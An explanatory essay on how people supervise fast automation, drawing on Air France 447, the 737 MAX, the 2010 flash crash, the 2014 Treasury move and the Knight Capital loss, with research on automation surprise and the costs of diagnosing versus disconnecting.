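### Losing track of the automation

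In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods began studying how pilots lose track of automation. Much of their work concerns modes, which are settings that change what a control or display means. For example, a flight director guides the pilot to stay level in a mode that holds altitude, but it can guide the pilot into a climb in a mode that holds vertical speed. On older aircraft, modes mostly changed when a pilot selected a new one. Newer systems also change modes by themselves when the aircraft reaches a target or a sensor fails, and the only sign may be a few letters on a display.

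In an experiment Sarter and Woods published in 1994, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated trip designed to test what they knew about the automation. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of which mode was active or from gaps in their understanding of how the system worked. The gaps mattered most in unusual situations when time was short, because in routine flying the pilots could rely on a few familiar methods.

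On Flight 447, the flight directors disappeared when the speed readings disagreed and came back automatically when two of them matched. The autopilot would have stayed off until someone pressed a button. Before the fault, the flight directors had been guiding the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude, but they came back in a mode that held the rate of climb, first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. Neither pilot called out the change. For most of the 54-second stall warning, the flight director bars on the junior co-pilot's display were guiding him to keep climbing, and BEA thinks he probably tried to follow them.

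The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the broader problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the parts that they don't know how to automate. The operator's job is then to watch a machine that nearly always works, which people can't do well for long, and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

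Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster, the person can't check in real time whether each decision is right. At best, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task for a human.

The crew's training records fit Bainbridge's argument about practice. Neither co-pilot had practised flying the A330 by hand at high altitude, where the aircraft normally flies within about 1.5 degrees of the angle that sets off the stall warning. Both had practised with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise was set soon after take-off, in normal law and without alarms. Bainbridge's argument can't fully explain the accident, though, because the crews in the 13 earlier cases also flew highly automated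 aircraft and coped.

### How common are surprises, and does training help?

Accident reports can't show how often automation surprises pilots without doing harm. De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* (2017), and the pilots reported about three surprises each a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases were typical, an average pilot would have such a surprise less than once every three years. These figures depend on memory, and pilots probably forget small surprises sooner than alarming ones, so the true rate of surprises could be higher and the harmful share lower.

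A pilot who meets three harmless surprises a year has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. It is hard to call that pilot complacent for reacting calmly or waiting a moment to see whether an odd reading goes away.

Researchers disagree more about what causes the surprises. One view attributes a surprise to the individual pilot's failure to monitor well enough. The sensemaking view holds that a surprise arises from the interaction between people and instruments, when new information no longer fits an understanding that had worked until then. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the two views using data from airline pilots and found that the sensemaking model fitted well. Their result gives some support to designing displays that help a crew find a new explanation, which telling pilots to pay closer attention would not provide. But the evidence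 comes from the field, where researchers can't vary one cause at a time as they can in a simulator.

In 2013, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how expecting an emergency affects pilots' responses. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them three emergencies that airlines regularly rehearse: a stall, a sudden shift in the wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies in the form familiar from training and also without the usual cues. In the familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way. When the emergencies were unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

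A lack of basic skill can't explain the difference, because the same pilots had just shown that they could perform the manoeuvres. Routine training had given them plenty of practice at responding, but much less at recognising what to respond to. Eighteen pilots is a small sample, and pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so a surprise there should be milder than one at night over the ocean.

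Annemarie Landman and colleagues reached a similar result with stalls alone. In their 2017 experiment, twenty airline pilots each recovered from one stall they expected and one they did not, and they had more trouble following the recovery procedure in the unexpected stall. Landman's group distinguishes startle, a brief physical reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. They say that pilots recover from startle fairly soon, but that to recover from surprise they have to find a new frame, which stress makes harder.

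A year later, the researchers tested a remedy. Two groups of ten pilots practised handling an aircraft with control problems. One group had predictable exercises, while the other had varied exercises that came without warning. The group with varied training did better on a later test with a problem that neither had practised, and there was no significant difference between the groups on familiar problems. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the experiment didn't establish how long the benefit lasts.

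Varied training also has limits. The BEA says that a loss of speed readings can produce many different combinations of warnings, or none, and that no programme could rehearse them all. It recommended adding surprise to simulator exercises, but also changes to the aircraft. It asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, the only reading from which the crew could have seen directly that they were stalling.

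### The 737 MAX: assuming that pilots would understand

Every aircraft design includes assumptions about what its pilots will do when something fails. Regulators had classified a loss of speed readings on the A330 as "major", below the most dangerous categories, partly because they expected a crew to steady the aircraft and identify the fault quickly. After flight 447, the BEA wrote that the accident did not support the classification's assumptions about how crews would behave.

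Boeing made a similar assumption about the 737 MAX. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack. If MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a familiar fault, in which the motor that adjusts the tail runs when it should not, and to correct it with the standard procedure. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

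In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its review of how Boeing had tested the assumption. Boeing's engineers had reproduced the unwanted tail movement in the simulator, but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots faced one problem at a time. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made one control column shake continuously to warn of a stall and set off alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. The crews had to deal with these while the nose repeatedly dropped. The NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions and recommended that manufacturers account for the effect of all the alerts a fault could produce.

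The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft encountered the same fault, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. But a design that depends on a quick diagnosis needs most crews to make it in realistic conditions, and Boeing had no test showing that they would.

The crew of flight 447 didn't act on a correct stall warning. On the 737 MAX, a bad reading triggered a false stall warning and also caused software to push the nose down, so a rule such as "always believe the stall warning" would not have solved both problems.

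### What carries over to cyber defence

Some of this research probably applies to anyone who supervises fast automation. Like pilots, network defenders face many simultaneous alerts that show consequences but not their cause, and an exercise they expect may test their recall more than their recognition. But the two jobs differ greatly, and the differences don't all make the same job harder.

Airline pilots train for a particular type of aircraft, with instruments in known positions and procedures that specialists have written for the most common faults. An analyst may have to investigate an unfamiliar system that someone changed that morning. If practice transfers poorly to unexpected events even in a cockpit, it may transfer less well to a network that keeps changing, though simulator studies of pilots cannot show whether it does.

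Pilots also face no adversary in an ordinary technical failure. Ice crystals blocked the probes on flight 447, which later cleared without help. An intruder can react to being noticed, and can delete logs, imitate a fault or wait until the defenders have gone home. Waiting for a reading to recover is often sensible in aviation, but in a network it may give an attacker more time.

Unlike a flight crew, who cannot pause a flight, defenders can often disconnect a machine, preserve its memory and study it the next day, though they lose whatever service it provided. The nearest equivalent for the pilots of flight 447 was to hold the nose at 5 degrees with climb thrust, and they would still have had to keep flying while they worked out what was wrong.

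## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss in the next ten. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 998.5 points on the day, or 9.2%. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

On 6 May, many trading firms stopped trading because they could no longer trust their data. Unlike the pilots of Air France 447, they took the safe action available to them. This protected each firm, but it also removed buyers from a market that was short of them.

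### Futures, market makers and fast traders

The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that follows an index of 500 large US companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that afternoon. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, so that if its shares fall, it gains on the futures.

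Market makers are firms that offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the small difference between the two prices. High-frequency traders use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they usually hold very little by the end of the day. Many of them act as market makers but have no duty to keep trading when prices swing sharply. A market is liquid when it has enough waiting buy and sell orders for someone to trade a large amount without moving the price much.

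### Thirteen minutes and a five-second pause

Most of what is known about the sequence of events comes from a report that staff of two US regulators published on 30 September 2010. The regulators were the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares.

Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the seller, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

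The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The company had made a sale of this size once in the past year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

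High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and at about 2:41 they began selling what they had bought. Other firms bought the falling futures and sold shares to offset them, which spread the fall to the stock market. With few long-term buyers, the fast traders increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

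The algorithm's 9% rule counted a contract passed between two fast traders in the same way as one bought by an investor who meant to keep it. The 27,000 contracts that changed hands in those 14 seconds would by themselves have permitted

$$0.09 \times 27{,}000 \approx 2{,}400$$

further sales, twelve times the number that the fast traders had taken on. Heavy trading therefore sped up the selling just when there was least demand.

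People watching the E-mini would have found this hard to see. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about how the inquiry worked, SEC adviser Berman (2010) said that all the waiting buy orders together covered about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 when the price reached its low. But orders within about a tenth of a per cent of the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon, the gap between the best buying and selling prices remained very narrow even as prices dropped, and volume was high. A trader who used these familiar signs would have read them correctly but wrongly concluded that the market was liquid.

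At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the rule halts trading if the latest price would trigger a chain of these orders and push the E-mini more than six points further. The rule had already operated several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

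When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) attributed the recovery to the pause, saying it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. That is plausible, because the price was falling steeply until the last second before the pause. But the E-mini was by then over 5% cheaper than a few minutes earlier, so the price might have recovered without the pause. The pause rule didn't require anyone to understand the crash, and nobody did in those five seconds. The fund's algorithm was still selling, and it sold about half of its contracts while the price was recovering.

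Individual shares fared worse than the E-mini and reached their most extreme prices after it had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent, while a few other companies' shares sold for around $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Market makers who had to quote prices at all times had posted "stub quotes", which were so low or so high that they never expected anyone to accept them. Once the real buy orders had gone, orders to sell at any price reached the stub quotes. For about 86% of securities, however, the day's low was within 10% of the 2:40 price.

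### Greece, a typing error, or bad data?

News reports first blamed the crash on Greece, where crowds were protesting against budget cuts. Television channels showed the protests as prices fell. Within hours, reports of a typing error had displaced that explanation. According to VentureBeat's *Stock market snafu*, CNBC was reporting that somebody had meant to sell several million shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, but had typed "billion". *Dow Plunges Nearly 1,000 Points After Possible Trader Error on P&G Stock* (Glickel and Ventura, 2010) added that Citigroup, the bank linked to the alleged error, had no evidence that it was involved.

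People mistook the fall in Procter & Gamble's share price for the cause of the crash, when it was the most visible result. The shortage of buyers had begun in futures and then spread to shares. Procter & Gamble also fell over several minutes, whereas a single mistaken order should have produced one sudden drop. A typing error was still a reasonable explanation, because the shares had fallen by 36%, which no news about the company could explain, and PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Markets Suffer Unexplained Plunge, Regain Ground by Closing* (2010) quoted a New York Stock Exchange spokesman who confirmed "a number of erroneous trades".

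The regulators adopted none of these stories. On the day of the crash, SEC and CFTC (2010) said only that they were reviewing "unusual trading activity". Twelve days later their staff had six working hypotheses and no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out.

Many trading firms' programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market before resuming. Staff had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real or something was wrong with the data. According to Berman, they told the SEC that they could not trade if it was a data problem, and did not necessarily want to if it wasn't. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they hadn't heard about yet.

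Both frames led to the same action, so the firms didn't need to decide between them. The physicians who treated the falling blood pressure before finding its cause were in a similar position, and their treatment worked. In the market, however, each firm's precaution made conditions worse for everyone else. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% a minute before their low, and Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying would have held them there. No buyer stepped in, and the shares fell another 13 percentage points before rising by more than 25% in five minutes.

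This looks like "the deal of the century", as Berman called it, partly because the price recovered. A firm that bought at 2:46 didn't know whether real news was coming. It also didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel, because they chose the 60% threshold afterwards. A firm that bought shares cheaply and resold them could have had its purchase cancelled but not its sale.

The investigators had expected the firms they interviewed to talk about differences between exchanges, such as the New York Stock Exchange's practice of slowing trading in a share after a large move, and about exchanges that had stopped sending orders to one another. But firms said neither had stopped them from trading. Some had noticed delays in the public price feeds, but most firms that supplied liquidity relied on direct feeds from the exchanges.

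The event lasted a few minutes, but a dedicated SEC team then took three months to combine the exchanges' records of share orders into one database. The team still analysed the data mostly minute by minute, because people who knew the systems warned that nobody could reconstruct trading to the millisecond.

### Did one large sale cause the crash?

In their September report, the regulators treated the fund's sale as the main factor. They argued that it overwhelmed the E-mini's buyers in a nervous market, that fast traders and arbitrageurs passed the selling pressure on, and that firms then withdrew from trading shares.

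The CME immediately objected, calling the sale a legitimate hedge and pointing out that 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale (quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that five months of work had produced many impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. Nanex, a market data company, examined the fund's trading records and reported that its algorithm had mostly offered contracts slightly above the current price and waited for buyers, which puts less downward pressure on the price than selling to existing bidders.

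The objection about volume is weaker than it looks, because much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The regulators also counted long-term investors' net trades, and found that between 2:32 and 2:45 the net sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts while the net buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund's algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of those net sales, or over two-fifths. Without it, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales if everyone else had behaved in the same way, but people react to one another's trades, so nobody can be sure that they would have.

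Nanex's observation is harder to answer, because if the algorithm waited for buyers, somebody else made the aggressive sales that drove the price down in the final minutes. Berman conceded that the fund's individual sales did not line up with all the price moves, but he said the sale affected prices indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) later proposed another link between the sale and the crash. They found that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with share prices broke down shortly before the worst of the fall, which cut the contract off from buyers elsewhere.

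### What the fast traders did

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the crash on computer systems and high-frequency trading, according to *The Flash Crash*, a presentation of early findings by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with the account behind each one. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made it more violent. In the version published in 2017, they found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

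The two conclusions are compatible. High-frequency traders normally buy an asset and sell it moments later, which helps the market when long-term buyers will arrive soon. On 6 May, those buyers were slow to arrive. The traders' programs did nothing unusual, so a supervisor watching for odd behaviour by any one of them might have had no reason to intervene.

Berman reported similar findings for shares. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of trading by value on 6 May, about their usual share. Roughly half of their orders used up liquidity and half supplied it, which doesn't support either the view that they stabilise prices or the view that they caused the wave of selling. However, they followed the market down and cut back their trading considerably after 2:45.

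### Could anyone have seen it coming?

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that a warning had been available. Their indicator, VPIN, measures how one-sided trading is. It splits trading into $n$ equal batches of $V$ contracts and compares the contracts sold, $S_i$, with those bought, $B_i$, in each batch:

$$\text{VPIN} = \frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |S_i - B_i|$$

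Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a trade counts as a sale here if the seller set it off by accepting a waiting buy order. If each batch of 10,000 contracts contains 7,000 sales and 3,000 purchases, VPIN is 0.4. A high value suggests that market makers keep buying from people who know more than they do, and may soon stop trading. Easley and colleagues found that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash.

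Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. By their calculation, VPIN reached its record after the crash, and it predicted volatility mainly because it rises automatically when trading is heavy. The original method used price changes to infer whether the buyer or the seller had initiated each trade, so when the price dropped within a short interval, it counted most of that interval's trades as sales. In a further study, Andersen and Bondarenko used records precise enough to show which side had initiated each trade, and found that VPIN calculated from these records moved in the opposite direction.

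Easley and colleagues defended the indicator in a rejoinder, and the two sides still disagree. Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case because the more precise records support it. VPIN's supporters also chose and tested it when they already knew about the crash, and it is much easier to find a measure that rose before a crash than to name one in advance.

### The man in Hounslow

In October 2010, WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quoted an analyst who concluded from the official report that there had been "no market manipulation". In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. US authorities charged him with manipulating the market on many days, including 6 May 2010.

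Sarao was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. His program placed large orders to sell slightly above the current price and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. For about two hours before the crash, these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up more than a fifth of all the waiting sell orders in the E-mini. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling to come. Sarao made about $880,000 that day.

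Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, which established that he had manipulated the market. How much he contributed to the crash is much less certain. The CFTC alleged that his orders worsened the imbalance that led to it. But he turned the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when the market did not crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

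The exchange had questioned some of his cancelled orders in 2009 and wrote to him on 6 May to remind him that orders should be genuine. So it had noticed him, but as a possible rule-breaker rather than as part of a developing crash. The researchers who later studied trading records could easily miss him too, because a cancelled order leaves no trade.

Researchers broadly agree that a trader placed a large hedge in a nervous market, buy orders then ran out, fast traders passed contracts among themselves, and firms then withdrew from trading shares. Researchers disagree about what would have happened if one of these had been missing, and they may never be able to settle this with more detailed records of that afternoon.

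### Crashes shorter than a reaction time

The crash of 6 May was slow enough for people to watch as it happened. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, by Neil Johnson and colleagues, describes 18,520 extreme price movements that were each over within a second and a half. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. There were more than ten such events on an average trading day.

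Johnson's group inferred that the fastest of these events involved only machines reacting to one another, partly because even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in check.

Later studies question that inference. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) found that in at least 60% of cases, a single market order, an instruction to trade at once at the best available price, caused the largest part of the price change. A person could have placed that order, so a chain of algorithms reacting to one another isn't needed to explain it. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes largely to US trading rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. Traders could send an order to several exchanges at once and use up the best prices on each, while the rules protected only the best price at each exchange.

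*Ultrafast Extreme Events* adds evidence that thin liquidity matters most. Its sample of 100 heavily traded shares had 526 events in 2014 and, with a slightly different set of companies, 1,461 in 2021. The largest jumps tended to come after very little trading, and most events occurred just after the main trading day opened or closed, when many traders are cancelling orders. When few orders are waiting, anyone's trade can move the price a long way. The rise between the two years may not be a trend, because 444 of the 2021 events involved one company, American Airlines, on one day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against the share had to buy it back.

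These objections concern the cause of the events rather than their speed. They matter for prevention because a limit on order size would help against single large trades but do little against algorithms that trigger one another.

### The Treasury market, 15 October 2014

US government bonds, or Treasuries, trade in one of the largest and most liquid markets in the world. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year bond, which is the buyer's return, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but ended the day only 0.06 points below its opening level. In the twelve minutes after 9:33 am, it fell by about 0.16 points and recovered. According to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015), yields had moved further within a day only three times since 1998, each time after an important policy announcement. This time there had been only some disappointing retail sales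 figures, released an hour earlier.

Five US agencies, including the CFTC and SEC, investigated using trading data that outsiders could not get, as the U.S. Treasury noted when their report was published in July 2015. They found several familiar features. For six minutes, banks offered few or no bonds for sale. Some high-frequency firms often traded with themselves, which adds to volume without changing what the firm holds.

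But the agencies found no equivalent of the 75,000 contracts. Proskauer's *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause* quotes their statement that the analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement". After nine months of work with privileged data, they had only a list of contributing conditions, so a trader who couldn't explain the move at 9:39 that morning had not necessarily missed anything.

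## Knight Capital, 2012: a repair that made the loss worse

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made more than 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Investigators traced the loss to one server that was still running old code, whereas they never found a single cause for the 2014 jump in Treasury prices.

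The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, warned in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the order is not a postmortem. The SEC's job was to check Knight's conduct against SEC rules, so it wrote little about what the staff saw or why their actions made sense to them. Most of the evidence about the staff's perspective comes from anonymous sources in the press and one self-described second- or third-hand account.

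### One server out of eight

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS took in a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent out one or more child orders to fill it. An old function called Power Peg also did this, and a counter stopped it once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, the unused function could no longer stop once a parent order was filled.

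In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reported that the exchange created the programme partly to take business from Knight. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" marked an order for the exchange's programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

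Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

### The 97 emails

At about 8:01 am on 1 August, SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system started sending emails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

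Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Anyone who opened one would have read that Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, was disabled. That would have seemed harmless to a reader who didn't know that the new code was supposed to have replaced Power Peg on every server.

Allspaw asks whether the system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. Knight has not published an answer. If similar messages arrived every week and never mattered, ignoring them was ordinary triage.

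### What staff saw in the 45 minutes

When the market opened, Power Peg began filling customer orders and kept trading after they were filled. It made about 19,000 trades for each of 212 orders, or nearly 1,500 trades a second overall. Nanex, the data company that had examined the flash crash, saw a pattern of buying at the higher quoted price and almost immediately selling at the lower one. International Business Times reported that this happened about 40 times a second in Exelon's shares.

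Knight was also left with positions it didn't want. It held $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short another $3.15 billion in 74, so it would have to buy those shares back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | The emails begin |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up |
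| Third minute | Trading volume on the exchange is 116% above its recent average |
| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at six times the average |
| 10:15 | Volume is close to normal |

The volume figures come from an analysis by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. Their article, *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, also reports that Knight employees sent alarmed messages to managers within minutes. The time of the exchange's call comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Noticing the problem took Knight at most five minutes of the time budget. Explaining it, deciding what to do and doing it took the other 40.

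The unwanted shares were collecting in Knight's "33 Account", which held trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Such trades came from several sources, so a large total didn't show which program was responsible. The main risk monitor, PMON, lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. Staff could tell that something was badly wrong, but not where the fault was or exactly how fast the unwanted position was growing.

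According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second- or third-hand account, Knight's staff first suspected new trading algorithms and switched them off. They left the new retail programme running because it had passed its tests. Debug logs then led engineers to SMARS. This account differs from the SEC's on some details, including the number of servers. It is consistent with Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, whose sources said staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

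It isn't clear who stopped the trading. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the exchange called Knight several times and then decided to shut it off. In the second-hand account, Knight shut itself down at 10:15.

### The repair

During those 45 minutes, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Their frame was presumably that the new code was at fault, which was reasonable because the trouble had begun on the first morning that customers' orders used it. Returning to the last working version is also one of the first things engineers try. Allspaw asks whether anyone would find that step surprising.

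But the old code had worked only because no orders carried the reused flag. Staff restored it while flagged orders were still arriving, so those orders started Power Peg on the seven servers too.

The seven servers with the new code were handling their orders correctly, and only the server without it was misbehaving. This contradicted the frame, but to see it, staff had to compare the servers' output or check which version each was running. They believed that all eight had the same software, so they had little reason to do either. The repair also removed this evidence, because afterwards all eight servers could fail in the same way.

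Removing the new code from a single server would have been a safer test. If that server had started flooding the market with orders, staff would have learned that their diagnosis was wrong while six other servers were still working correctly.

The problem got worse after the repair, which was another clue. Staff may have found it hard to interpret because the monitor was lagging and trading had been growing since the opening. According to the second-hand account, they also kept rolling back trading algorithms, which didn't help. The SEC found that the repair made the problem worse but didn't give its time or cost. Volume peaked at 9:58, which would fit a repair shortly before then, but other traders were also reacting to the price swings, so the peak doesn't establish when the repair happened.

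In a statement the next day, Knight attributed the errors to its "installation of trading software" and said it had removed "this software" (quoted in The Global Treasurer, *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). The firm may still have blamed the new code, or the statement may have been a loose summary by people who already knew the new code wasn't the cause. Bloomberg reported on the dormant function in mid-August.

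### Diagnose first or disconnect first?

Knight Capital Group (2012) put the final cost at $461.1 million, of which $457.6 million was trading losses. Over 45 minutes, that is an average of about $10.2 million a minute, although Knight realised much of the loss later, when it got rid of the shares. The exchange cancelled trades in just six stocks, under rules that regulators had tightened after the flash crash.

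Disconnecting would have cost far less. Knight Capital Group's 2011 revenue was $1,404.5 million, or about $5.6 million per trading day, so losing a full day's revenue would have cost about as much as 33 seconds of the fault.

If Knight had disconnected everything at 9:35, when the exchange called, it would have lost $51 million by then, at the average rate. By staying off the market for the rest of the day, it would have given up at most another $5.6 million, for a total of about $57 million. Instead, Knight stayed connected while it tried to diagnose the problem, and lost about $460 million.

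Staff at 9:35 didn't know any of this, of course. A fairer test is how sure they needed to be. Let $p$ be the chance that the fault is real and will continue, $r$ the loss per minute, $T$ the minutes that a diagnosis will take, and $C$ the cost of disconnecting. Disconnecting first is cheaper on average when

$$p\,r\,T > C, \qquad \text{or here} \qquad p > \frac{5.6}{10.2 \times 40} \approx 1.4\%.$$

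Lost revenue understates $C$, because customers might have taken their business elsewhere. Even if $C$ was ten times the lost revenue, a 14% chance of a real fault would have justified disconnecting. The chance was surely higher than that, because the exchange was on the phone and unexplained positions were growing.

Whether to disconnect depends heavily on $r$, the loss per minute. If a fault loses $1,000 a minute, a 40-minute diagnosis costs $40,000, and leaving the market for a day would be a mistake. Knight's staff couldn't read $r$ reliably from their monitor, which is a reason to set the conditions for disconnecting in advance.

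Staff may also have had the less disruptive option of disconnecting only SMARS, which normally handled about 1% of US share trading, compared with 10% for the whole firm. If they had already traced the fault to SMARS when they began the repair, as the second-hand account says, they could have done this without knowing what was wrong inside it. According to the same account, they left it connected because they hoped to keep trading on a version they thought was sound.

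The delay baffled other traders. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that "even just a minute or two would have been surprising". Firms typically had a command that halted trading at once. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they would have had to make a very expensive decision without knowing whether anyone would support it.

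### The controls that were missing

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, including by blocking orders that would exceed preset financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but nothing happened when the account went over it. PMON didn't display the limits or raise alarms, so whoever was watching had to remember the number. At that morning's average rate of about $148 million a minute, the account would have passed its limit in under a second.

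Knight also had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically. Such a limit would have had to be much larger than $2 million to leave room for normal business. At the average rate, a limit that allowed $500 million of unwanted positions would have stopped trading after about three and a half minutes, with a loss of roughly $35 million. The limit would have worked without anyone knowing about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server. Knight already shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

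The SEC listed other gaps. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have revealed thousands of trades for each customer order. Its cap on order prices didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Knight also had no written procedure for installing new code in SMARS, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

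Allspaw objects that terms such as "reasonably designed" get their meaning from the outcome, since Knight's controls would have seemed adequate the day before. His criticism is fair for the findings about the emails and the double-check. If the second-hand account is right, the installation script failed to reach one server but still reported success, so a colleague who checked only that report would have missed the error too. The criticism is weaker for the financial limits, because the SEC had asked for those almost two years before the loss.

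Varma, who had called the official flash crash report superficial, thinks in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* that Knight's worst failure was not retesting Power Peg in 2005, and that many of the SEC's other findings don't stand up. Varma argues that earlier programs had already checked the orders, and that one wouldn't expect every routine in a system to recheck the customer's password. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the orders were fine when they entered SMARS and the fault arose inside it, so only a check on its output could have caught it.

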